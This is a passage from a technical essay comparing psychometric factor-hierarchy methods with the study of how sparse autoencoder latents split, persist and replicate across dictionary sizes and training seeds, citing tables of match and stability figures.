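ackwards' *Replicability-Gated Hierarchies* measures how precise the individual correlations are. The package draws 200 new samples from the 875 people, with replacement, and repeats the whole analysis on each. This time it uses ordinary correlations between the items, so the figures differ a little from those above. Emotional stability at level three correlates 0.985 with emotional stability at level five, with a 95 percent interval from 0.954 to 0.998. That pair is safely redundant. For level two and level five the correlation is 0.965, but the interval runs from 0.888 to 0.989 and so includes values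 below the threshold. The yes-or-no rule treats the two cases alike.

Other links are much less certain. The component that combines conscientiousness with openness at level three correlates 0.81 with conscientiousness at level five, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.96. The order of the links by strength could easily be different in another sample of 875 people.

These intervals do not remove the bias that comes from choosing the largest correlation. Each one describes the error in a single correlation as if the analyst had picked that pair in advance, regardless of how many others were searched to find it. To avoid this bias, ackwards recommends naming the pair of interest before looking at the table. A researcher who has already looked can estimate the chosen correlation again in people whose data were not used to choose it.

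The search is far larger for sparse autoencoders. Finding the best match for each latent in Bricken and colleagues' 512-latent dictionary among the 4,096 latents of the larger one takes about two million correlations. With billions of tokens, the sampling error should be tiny for latents that are often active. But many latents are active on very few tokens, and with so many comparisons, some of those could match well by chance.

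## Tracing how features split as the dictionary grows

To trace a split between two sparse dictionaries, a researcher first has to match the latents in the larger one to those in the smaller one. Psychologists match factors using a single number, the correlation between people's scores on them. Latents can be compared by their decoder directions as well as their activations, and two latents can agree closely on one and not at all on the other.

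### Matching by direction and by activation

Comparing decoder directions is cheaper. Each direction has length one, so the cosine similarity of two directions is the sum of the products of their entries. It is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles, and computing it takes only the dictionaries' weights, with no text. Psychologists know the same quantity as Tucker's congruence coefficient, which ackwards' *The Forbes Extension* computes from the loadings of each item $i$ on factors $a$ and $b$:

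$$\phi(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_{ia}\lambda_{ib}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_{ia}^2 \, \sum_i \lambda_{ib}^2}}$$

For latents, decoder entries replace loadings and the denominator is 1. Psychologists conventionally call two sets of loadings nearly identical when the value is above 0.95, whereas SAE researchers often count two latents as a match at 0.7 or higher.

The alternative is to run both dictionaries on the same tokens and measure how well the activations agree. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* defines the activation similarity of latents $j$ and $k$ as

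$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

where $f_j$ is the activation of latent $j$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs. This is a correlation without the step of subtracting the means.

The two measures give different results for a perfect split. Suppose a latent in the small dictionary has three children in the larger one. Each child has the parent's direction and activation values but is active on a different third of the parent's tokens. A child's activation similarity to its parent is the square root of its share of the parent's total squared activation, as proved in the same paper. If the shares are equal, each similarity is √(1/3), or 0.58. The squares of the three similarities add up to 1, as the squared correlations of extraversion and agreeableness with their parent did. The decoder cosine is 1 for every child, so a researcher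 who compared directions would find three perfect matches for this latent, but one who required an activation similarity of 0.7 would find none.

The paper also proves that the measures can disagree completely, one giving a similarity of 1 and the other 0, even when both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly. In practice they agree more closely. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents and found that, among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, one measure accounts for 87 percent of the variance in the other.

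Bricken and colleagues used a version of activation similarity that works well for splits. They computed the cosine between two latents' activations twice, once over the tokens where the first latent is active and once over the tokens where the second is active, and took the larger value. A perfect child scores 1 however few of its parent's tokens it covers, because its activations equal its parent's wherever it is active. However, a latent that is active almost everywhere can look like the parent of many unrelated latents.

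None of these measures tests how a latent affects the model's output. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that a high cosine means only that two latents write in similar directions. Researchers could instead remove each latent's contribution and compare the changes in the output, but they would have to rerun the model for every latent. Studies of dictionary size have mostly relied on directions and activations.

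### Early observations

Besides the base64 family, Bricken and colleagues traced a family of latents for words in technical text. Their 512-latent dictionary has three of these. One is active on "the" in mathematical prose and makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to follow. The 16,384-latent dictionary has separate versions of this latent for machine learning, abstract algebra and the physics of gravitation. The machine learning version makes "dataset" more likely. The researchers linked two latents when their similarity exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the graph small enough to read. They described the result as "more complex than a tree", because latents merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next.

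In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary becomes two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. But the two larger dictionaries also have a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart nearby in the smallest dictionary. Similarly, most of the variance in agreeableness was missing from the questionnaire's four-component solution.

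How often a concept occurs largely determines how big a dictionary must be for the concept to get its own latent. Templeton and colleagues checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories, such as chemical elements and cities. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, that threshold is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents. The researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs in the largest dictionary, although the model could list them all.

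A larger dictionary therefore both splits old latents and adds new ones, but looking at a few chosen neighbourhoods is not enough to tell how much of the growth comes from each.

### Stitching latents into a smaller dictionary

Leask and colleagues devised a test for this, which they called stitching. They trained their eight dictionaries on 768-dimensional activations from the eighth layer of GPT-2 Small, using 300 million tokens and the same sparsity penalty for each. To check the results on a second model, they used two published dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

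Stitching is possible because a reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent. A researcher can therefore build a hybrid from a set $S$ of latents in the small dictionary and a set $T$ in the large one:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,d_i + \sum_{j \in T} f_j(x)\,d_j$$

Here $d_i$ is a decoder direction and $b$ is a weighted average of the two dictionaries' offsets, which are nearly identical. Adding one latent from the large dictionary to the complete small one lowers the reconstruction error if the latent carries information that the small dictionary lacks. If the small dictionary already has that information, the error rises because the hybrid counts it twice.

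The researchers added each latent of the 1,536-latent dictionary separately to the 768-latent dictionary. Latents whose closest match had a cosine below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and latents with closer matches tended to increase it. Because there are far too many combinations of latents to test, the researchers then classified latents by cosine instead, calling a latent novel if its best cosine is below the threshold and a reconstruction latent if it is above. For Gemma, latents began to increase the error at a lower cosine, and they set the threshold at 0.4.

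By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43 percent) are novel. One is active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the small dictionary have cosines of only about 0.3. On tokens where it is active, the small dictionary's squared error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher. Adding all 657 latents to the small dictionary reduces its error by almost 10 percent, roughly half the gap between the two dictionaries. Some of that reduction comes from having more latents active on each token. Differences in the random starting point explain little of the 43 percent, since 94 percent of latents had a match above 0.7 when the researchers compared dictionaries of the same size.

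The remaining 879 latents cover what 768 latents covered before. If every latent in the small dictionary has at least one close match, only about 111 of the 768 additional latents divide existing features more finely, and the others cover new material. Splitting would then account for the smaller part of the change at this first doubling.

Leask and colleagues could not simply add reconstruction latents, so they swapped them in. They built a bipartite graph by linking each small-dictionary latent to every large-dictionary latent whose cosine similarity with it exceeded the threshold. Latents connected directly or through other latents form a family. The researchers replaced all of a family's small-dictionary latents with its large-dictionary latents. By adding the novel latents and then swapping the families, they moved in steps from 768 latents to 12,288.

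Swapping almost always lowers L0, because the larger dictionary needs fewer active latents for the same content. Both adding and swapping reduced the error on average along this path, but most individual swaps increased it, so a family in the larger dictionary is not necessarily an improvement on the one it replaces.

| Dictionary size | Squared error | L0 | Share of language-model loss recovered |
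|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 35.2 | 0.915 |
| 1,536 | 2.22 | 39.5 | 0.942 |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 42.4 | 0.955 |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 43.8 | 0.965 |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 43.9 | 0.971 |
| 24,576 | 1.33 | 42.9 | 0.975 |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 42.4 | 0.978 |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 43.9 | 0.980 |

The last column compares the model's predictions using the reconstruction with its predictions when the layer's activations are all set to zero. A value of 1 means the reconstruction doesn't worsen the predictions. Error falls at every doubling, but by less each time. Over the first three doublings, L0 also rises, so part of the early improvement comes from using more latents per token. From 6,144 latents onward, L0 hardly changes, while the error falls by another 30 percent. At the largest size, fewer than one latent in 2,000 is active on a typical token.

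### Latents with several parents

Some families contain a large-dictionary latent that is close to two or more small-dictionary latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with colours and shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle. A larger one might have nine, one for each coloured shape, and represent a blue square with one active latent instead of two. This composition lowers the sparsity penalty. The blue-square latent has two parents, so drawing an arrow only to the closer one would leave out the other.

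The threshold of 0.7 only just detects such a latent. If the directions for blue and square are at right angles and contribute equally, the blue-square direction has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.707, with each. An equal blend of three such directions has a cosine of only about 0.577 with each, so the rule would classify it as novel even though it contains nothing new. Stitching would reveal the mistake, because adding a blend to a dictionary that already has its parts counts them twice, which raises the error. Most latents below the threshold reduced the error, so such blends cannot be most of the 657. But a count based on cosine alone may include some.

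The geometry can also put dissimilar latents in the same family. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so two small-dictionary latents linked through one large-dictionary latent can be at right angles to each other. Blue and square are in the same family in this graph for this reason. A large family may therefore be a chain of overlapping combinations rather than one broad latent that has split.

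### How high a cosine chance would produce

A threshold means little without an idea of how similar unrelated latents would be. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a cosine that averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. A researcher who compares a latent with $m$ of them and keeps the best match will find a higher value. The probability that a normally distributed number exceeds $t$ standard deviations shrinks roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$, so the best of $m$ lies near the point where $m\,e^{-t^2/2} = 1$. Solving for $t$ and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ gives an expected best cosine of about

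$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}} .$$

For GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the formula gives 0.13 with 768 candidates and 0.17 with 98,304. The 128-fold increase makes little difference because $m$ enters only through its logarithm. The formula slightly overestimates for dictionaries of these sizes. If directions were random, even the best of all 1.2 million pairs between the two smallest dictionaries would reach only about 0.19. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore far beyond chance, and the neighbours of the "make sure" latent, at 0.3, are more than twice as close as random directions would be.

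Unlike random directions, real decoder directions concentrate where activations vary most, because the dictionary is trained to reconstruct those activations. If the latents occupied only 100 of the 768 dimensions, the best of 768 random matches would have a cosine of about 0.36, and the neighbours of "make sure" would be unremarkable. Chance would produce a cosine of 0.7 only if the latents lay in fewer than 30 dimensions, which is hard to believe for a whole dictionary. Gemma's threshold of 0.4 has less margin, because with 16,384 candidates chance would produce it in about 120 dimensions.

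Related latents may also share part of their direction. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, looked at latents for words beginning with "ab", "ap" and other two-letter prefixes starting with "a". The typical cosine between two of these latents was 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents, but 0.008 in one of 131,072, about the same as for unrelated directions. They suggest that the smaller dictionary mixes a shared "begins with a" direction into each latent. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that cosines between latents and their nearest neighbours within a dictionary are well above the random level, though few are extremely high. A fairer baseline would use random directions with the same covariance as the model's activations.

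### Decomposing latents with a meta-SAE

If the latents in a large dictionary are combinations, it should be possible to decompose them. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and learned to reconstruct the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, with an average of four meta-latents active per direction. Because it has so few meta-latents, the meta-SAE must reuse them across many latents.

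The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. These decompositions are partial, since the meta-SAE explains 55 percent of the variance in the 49,152 directions. By the chance formula, the best of 2,304 random directions would account for about 2 percent of a given direction in 768 dimensions, and the best four for at most about 8 percent. Training would raise that figure somewhat even for random data, but 55 percent suggests that the latents have a good deal in common.

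To test whether the decompositions make sense, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o-mini write a description of each latent and meta-latent. They then showed it the descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The four wrong options described latents picked at random, so GPT-4o-mini could often have chosen correctly from the general topic alone. A harder test would use similar latents as the wrong options, such as other physicists when the correct answer is Einstein.

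The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest latent direction from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. So the latents of a large dictionary are, to a fair extent, sparse combinations of the latents of a small one. This connection is stronger than a set of pairwise matches because it covers latents with several parents.

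The overlap appears to grow with dictionary size. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fitted meta-SAEs one quarter as large as the dictionaries they decompose, again with four active meta-latents on average. In standard dictionaries, the variance explained by the meta-SAEs rose with dictionary size, reaching 55 percent at the largest. In nested dictionaries it stayed roughly constant and was 42 percent at the largest, so larger meta-SAEs alone do not explain the rise in standard dictionaries.

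*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) turns the diagnosis into a training method. It trains a dictionary of 20,480 latents for GPT-2 Large alongside a meta-SAE, with a loss that penalises latents the meta-SAE can easily rebuild. Compared with an ordinary dictionary of the same size, the latents' on-off patterns were 7.5 percent less correlated, and reconstruction error was 9.3 percent higher. Scores for how closely written descriptions fit the latents were 7.6 percent higher on average, although only 51.6 percent of matched latents improved. The ordinary dictionary has one latent for both senses of "too", while the penalised dictionary has separate latents for the senses in "too hot" and "me too". Changing the loss can therefore split a latent without enlarging the dictionary.

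### What a redundancy chase would involve

A redundancy chase would apply Forbes's procedure for factors to a series of dictionaries. Leask and colleagues' eight GPT-2 dictionaries have 195,840 latents in total, and comparing them across all 28 pairs of sizes would take 12.7 billion cosines, about twice the 6.4 billion needed for neighbouring sizes alone. Using decoder directions, this is a small computation by the field's standards. Comparing activations instead would require running all eight dictionaries on a large body of text.

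A researcher would start from each latent in the largest dictionary, find its closest match at every smaller size, and add that match to the chain if it passes the threshold when compared directly with the starting latent. Forbes's rule for choosing what to keep would need to change, because it always keeps the deepest level, which would contain 98,304 of the 195,840 latents, or about half. The useful output would be the short list of latents from smaller dictionaries that have no close match in the largest, since these are the broad units a researcher would lose by using only the largest dictionary.

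When ackwards applies the rule to factors instead of components, it requires a congruence above 0.95 as well as the score correlation of 0.9. Setting similar thresholds for latents, one for directions and one for activations, would prevent a narrow child from being counted as a copy of its parent just because it points the same way. No published study appears to have tested this proposal.

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues came closest to running a redundancy chase. They trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They called a latent persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6 percent of latents were persistent for Google's Gemini embedding model and 69.4 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron. These figures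 conflict with the common view that latents mostly break up as dictionaries grow.

The share depends on the size of the starting dictionary. For Gemini it was 59.2 percent at 512 latents and 48.5 percent at 32,768, although latents in the 32,768-latent dictionary could be matched in only two larger ones. Much of the shortfall at that size probably comes from random initialization, since a retrained dictionary of the same size matched only 54.5 percent of the original's latents. More frequently active latents were more likely to persist, which fits Templeton and colleagues' finding about frequent concepts.

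A latent can split even if its direction persists, because a perfect child has the same direction as its parent. Peng and colleagues therefore provide stricter evidence by matching latents by the correlation of their activations, which showed that 59.7 percent of the Gemini latents and 66.4 percent of the Nemotron latents were also persistent. The difference between the two kinds of matching matters in one family that they traced closely. With 512 latents in the dictionary, one responds to nearly all words beginning with "a". With 2,048, the latent closest to it in direction still responds to every word beginning with "ah" but to only 24 percent of those beginning with "ab", which have their own latent. With 131,072, a latent for the whole family appears again and responds to 95 percent of the "ab" words.

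A chain that stopped at the first missing link would record this latent as lost at 2,048 and miss its return in larger dictionaries. But the gap arose partly because the smaller dictionaries could use only 32 active latents per text, while the largest could use 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 as well, the dip disappeared. A redundancy chase would have to control for L0, or the effects of changing sparsity would look like effects of dictionary size.

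The table sets out how much of the psychologists' procedure researchers have carried over.

| Step for factors | Counterpart for latents | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Extract every level from the same data | Train a dictionary of each size on the same activations | Yes, by Leask and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues |
| Correlate scores across all pairs of levels | Compare directions or activations across all pairs of sizes | Yes, by Peng and colleagues |
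| Link near-identical units into chains | Follow each latent through all sizes | In part; Peng and colleagues record matches but build no chains |
| Keep one unit from each chain | Keep one latent from each chain | No, a proposal |
| Join each survivor to its strongest parent | Join each survivor to one or more parents | No, a proposal |

One-to-one matching, as Peng and colleagues used it, works well for finding latents that stay the same but poorly for following those that split. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* offers an alternative based on optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another while moving weight as little as possible. Each latent gets a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, and the method distributes that weight over similar latents in the other dictionary. In a perfect split, considered in isolation, the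 parent's weight divides among its children in proportion to their shares. The paper's experiments compare dictionaries of equal size, so the method is still untested across sizes.

Matching each latent to a combination of latents can preserve much of what one-to-one matching loses. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared two training runs using attribution graphs, which record how strongly latents influence one another. Rewriting each latent as a sparse combination of the other run's latents gave a reconstruction score of 0.57, while pairing latents one to one gave 0.22. The method's mathematics also holds for dictionaries of different sizes, but these scores come only from runs with different random seeds.

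*When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) instead learns the links between latents at up to four dictionary sizes, allowing each latent several parents. If every link led from one size to the next, no path could pass through more than four levels. But the learned graph has paths up to eight links long, and 394 latents lie deeper than the four sizes alone would allow. Some broad latents must therefore sit above narrower ones at the same dictionary size, which a comparison between sizes would miss.

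## Testing whether the units come back in new data or a new training run

Extracting another factor always explains more of the variance in a sample, even if that factor only reflects who happened to answer. Psychologists call it overextraction when an analyst extracts more factors than a new sample would support. They guard against it with retention rules, which give a plausible range for the number of factors, and replication checks, which show which factors come back when someone repeats the analysis.

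### Retention rules and why they disagree

The best-known retention rule is parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965. The analyst creates many data sets of the same size as the real one, but with unrelated items. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) describes doing this by shuffling each column separately. Each item keeps the same answers, but a row no longer belongs to one person, so any remaining correlation is due to chance. The analyst then compares each real eigenvalue with the shuffled eigenvalues of the same rank, and keeps a component if its eigenvalue exceeds their 95th percentile, or their median in a more lenient version.

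Chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 even in pure noise. With $p$ items and $n$ people, the largest noise eigenvalue is about $(1+\sqrt{p/n})^2$, or 1.37 for the 25-item questionnaire and its 875 people. All figures for the questionnaire in this section use ordinary correlations. The fifth component adds 6.0 percent of the variance, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1.5, so it exceeds the 1.37 expected from noise.

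Parallel analysis can miss a weak factor when there is also a strong one. The eigenvalues of 25 items add up to 25. If a general factor has an eigenvalue of 10, the other 24 add up to 15, an average of 0.63. A second factor with an eigenvalue of 1.2 would be nearly twice that average, but parallel analysis would reject it because the second eigenvalue of random data is about 1.3. Dobriban and Owen have proposed a version that removes the strong factors before testing for weaker ones.

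Other rules use no random data. The minimum average partial rule removes the components one at a time and computes the average squared correlation left among the items. This average falls as long as the removed components capture what items share, and rises once they capture what is specific to single items. In ackwards, it falls from 0.0254 with one component to 0.0160 with five, then rises to 0.0172 with six. Another rule, very simple structure, keeps only the largest loading of each item and measures how well the remaining loadings reproduce the correlations. It gives four factors, or five if each item keeps two loadings. Parallel analysis gives five components but six factors.

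The rules disagree because they measure different things. A small factor that affects only three items may explain more variance than noise does and still make the grouping of items less simple. As the number of people grows, the noise eigenvalues shrink towards 1, so parallel analysis keeps smaller factors, while very simple structure has no threshold that changes in this way. The known biases of the rules are also unreliable guides. According to the package, parallel analysis on components tends to keep too many, but here it keeps fewer than parallel analysis on factors.

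Researchers have applied parallel analysis to data from language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) used it on a table of models' benchmark scores and kept five factors. *semanticfa* (2026) replaced people's answers with a language model's embeddings of the questionnaire items and compared the eigenvalues with those from 100 sets of random embeddings. Both analyses use the eigenvalues of a matrix. An SAE has no eigenvalue for each latent, so its users need another quantity to compare with chance.

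### Everett's split-half test

A component can beat random data and still take a different form in the next sample. In 1983 Everett proposed a direct check, which ackwards now runs at every level of a bass-ackwards analysis. The analyst divides the sample at random into halves A and B, extracts the same number of components from each, and pairs each component in A with its counterpart in B. Each half supplies weights for turning answers into scores. The analyst applies both sets of weights to everyone in the full sample, so each person gets two scores for extraversion, one from each half's weights. The correlation between these scores is the comparability coefficient. In the notation of Waller's formula, it is

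$$r = \frac{w_A^{\top} R\, w_B}{\sqrt{(w_A^{\top} R\, w_A)(w_B^{\top} R\, w_B)}}$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two halves' weights for one pair of components and $R$ is the correlation matrix of the full sample. Since both scores describe the same people, only a difference in the weights can lower the correlation.

By convention, a component counts as replicated if its coefficient is at least 0.90. Goldberg and colleagues used this threshold in 2005 to choose the number of factors in Greek personality adjectives, but later bass-ackwards studies mostly dropped the check. Some psychologists require 0.95 before they treat two factors as interchangeable, though neither threshold is a statistical test.

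For the questionnaire, the package randomly split the data in half ten times, with about 437 people in each half, and took each component's median coefficient across the ten splits.

| Number of components | Typical component | Weakest component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

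The package's recommended rule is to judge a level by its weakest component, which makes five the deepest level to interpret. Judging by the typical component alone would have led an analyst to accept six. At seven, the weakest component drops to −0.24 in its worst split, so the two halves have unrelated components in the same position.

The weakest component at level three, which joins conscientiousness with openness, replicates less well than any component at level five. Its correlation with the level-five conscientiousness component was also very uncertain. A broad unit can therefore be less stable than the narrower ones that replace it.

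The evidence against a sixth component is much weaker than the evidence against a seventh. The sixth misses a conventional floor by 0.02, and the test estimates it from 437 people, about half of the 875 that the full analysis would use. It might reach the floor in a larger sample. Two of the retention rules had allowed six components, but those rules could not have shown that one of the six was unstable.

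### A new seed, new data or a new model

Components do not depend on a random start, so only the people need to change in Everett's test. An SAE also depends on its seed, the number that sets the random values training starts from. A researcher testing whether a latent comes back must therefore say whether the data, the seed or both have changed.

| What changes | Equivalent in psychology | What it means if the latent is missing |
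|---|---|---|
| The seed | None for components | Training can reach several different solutions |
| The sample of text | Split halves | The latent may depend on that sample |
| The language model | Roughly, a new population | The latent may be peculiar to one model |

Training a dictionary on new text resembles a split-half test. A closer equivalent would be to divide a body of text in two, train a dictionary on each half from the same seed, run both encoders on all the text and correlate the activations of matched latents. No published study appears to have done this. Most studies change only the seed, which tests the stability of the training procedure on the same data.

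*PhysSAE* (2026) studied small networks that solve physics equations, varying the seeds of the SAEs and of the networks separately. Matched decoder directions from different SAE seeds had a mean cosine of only about 0.35. However, the paper's measure of where causal effects are localised was stable across network seeds. A summary of the whole dictionary can therefore replicate even when the individual latents don't.

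Some dictionaries are also less independent than they seem because their training runs began from the same random directions. Two such runs can agree because neither has moved far from its starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that Google DeepMind told them every dictionary in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this explains an earlier success in matching latents between neighbouring layers. Similarly, *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of the archetypal SAE design to shared starting values.

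### How many latents come back under a new seed

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched latents between the two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. In dictionaries for Pythia-160M, a small language model, 42 percent of 32,768 latents were shared, compared with 30 percent of about 131,000 for the much larger Llama 3 8B.

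Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 percent of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted its activity well, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. So an interpretable latent may not reappear in the next run, and any single run misses some that another would have found.

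Agreement between runs depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. These were TopK dictionaries, with $k$ latents active on each token. Dictionaries with the older L1 penalty agree more, which fits the 94 percent that Leask and colleagues found for small GPT-2 dictionaries. Within TopK, agreement falls as $k$ rises. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three seeds of an 8,192-latent dictionary on Pythia-70M. They called a latent stable if it had a decoder match of at least 0.7 in both other runs. 64 percent of latents were stable at $k=64$, 56 percent at $k=128$ and 3 percent at $k=256$. At $k=256$ most latents had almost stopped firing, but only about 16 percent of the rest were stable.

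To check how well latents would match by chance, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary. This keeps the angles between its latents but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no match reached 0.7. Like random directions, this baseline is slightly too easy to beat, because real dictionaries all favour the directions in which activations vary most. The researchers' comparison of activations makes up for this weakness. Stable latents and their matches had a median correlation of 0.90, whereas the second-best matches had a median of at most 0.03.

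That median equals Everett's floor of 0.90, so about half of the matches that passed on direction would fall short on activation. The comparison is rough because the floor comes from questionnaire scores, which are seldom zero, but it still suggests that a cosine of 0.7 is the more lenient standard.

Researchers may be able to guess which latents are stable from a single run. Lim and colleagues did so using six measurements. Given a random stable latent and a random unstable one, their classifier ranked the stable one higher 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent when it used only how often latents were active. The best single predictor was crowding, the mean cosine between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Latents in crowded regions came back more often, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

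### Stable subspaces with unstable axes

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2, using different seeds. They took one dictionary as a reference and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each of its latents. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 percent of them, but most latents reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none.

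The researchers called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. Removing unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for the unstable latents' lower activity. Written descriptions of unstable latents mentioned a "substring" 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable latents, which more often responded to phrases and grammatical constructions.

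As a group, though, the unstable latents had decoder directions that occupied a smaller part of the activation space than those of stable latents, and much the same part in every run, so they were not random. A psychologist would recognise this as a problem of rotation, in which two analysts agree on the plane that two factors span but draw different axes in it. A sparsity penalty removes most of that freedom, but some may remain where many features share a few dimensions.

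Gerasimov and colleagues showed in artificial data that some latents can fail to come back in a new training run. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. The latents for the plane came back only about a quarter of the time, though the learned latents spanned a similar region in each run.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less striking because the shared region is large. The unstable latents fill between 59 and 65 percent of the 768 dimensions, by the paper's measure of effective dimension. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60 percent of the squared length of any vector, so only overlap between runs above this level is meaningful. The researchers say that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable latent.

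They also built a new dictionary from the repeated runs. They pooled the latents, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and then briefly trained the result. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary and contained far fewer unstable latents. This is the closest anyone has come yet to a minimum replication requirement for latents, although some of the chosen latents became less reproducible during the final training.

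### Stability at different dictionary sizes

Gerasimov and colleagues also measured the share of stable latents at three dictionary sizes, for three layers in each of three language models.

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 45% | 44% | 43% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42% | 56% | 63% |
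| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | 57% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46% | 53% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 65% | 65% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56% | 55% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68% | 63% | 51% |

From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the share of stable latents falls in seven of the nine rows, though sometimes only slightly, and rises clearly in the other two. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement in larger dictionaries. But even where the share falls, the number of stable latents grows. In layer 18 of Gemma, it rises from about 11,200 to about 33,400.

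These rows show no drop like the one from 0.97 to 0.58 in the questionnaire. If researchers judged each dictionary by its weakest latent, as psychologists judge a level by its weakest factor, they would reject every dictionary, including the smallest. A minimum stability for SAEs therefore has to apply to individual latents. A larger dictionary may then be useful for its additional stable latents, even if it also has more unstable ones.

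Part of the decline may come from the amount of training. A larger dictionary trained on the same number of tokens has fewer examples for each latent, and longer training makes dictionaries agree more. Results on artificial data suggest that limited training is not the whole explanation. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated activations from known directions and gave every method the same million examples. As the number of true directions rose from 3,072 to 12,288, the mean cosine between TopK's directions and the true ones fell from 0.98 to 0.18. Their own method, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input, recovered the directions almost perfectly at every size, so the examples contained enough information to find them even when TopK did not.

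### More text and smaller weights

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent.

| Dictionary for Gemma 2 2B | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, a variant of TopK | 2.2% shared | 16.9% | 28.9% |
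| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 28.4% shared | 41.1% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at the smaller budgets, so measuring it did not reveal that the latents were still changing. The results were similar for two other language models.

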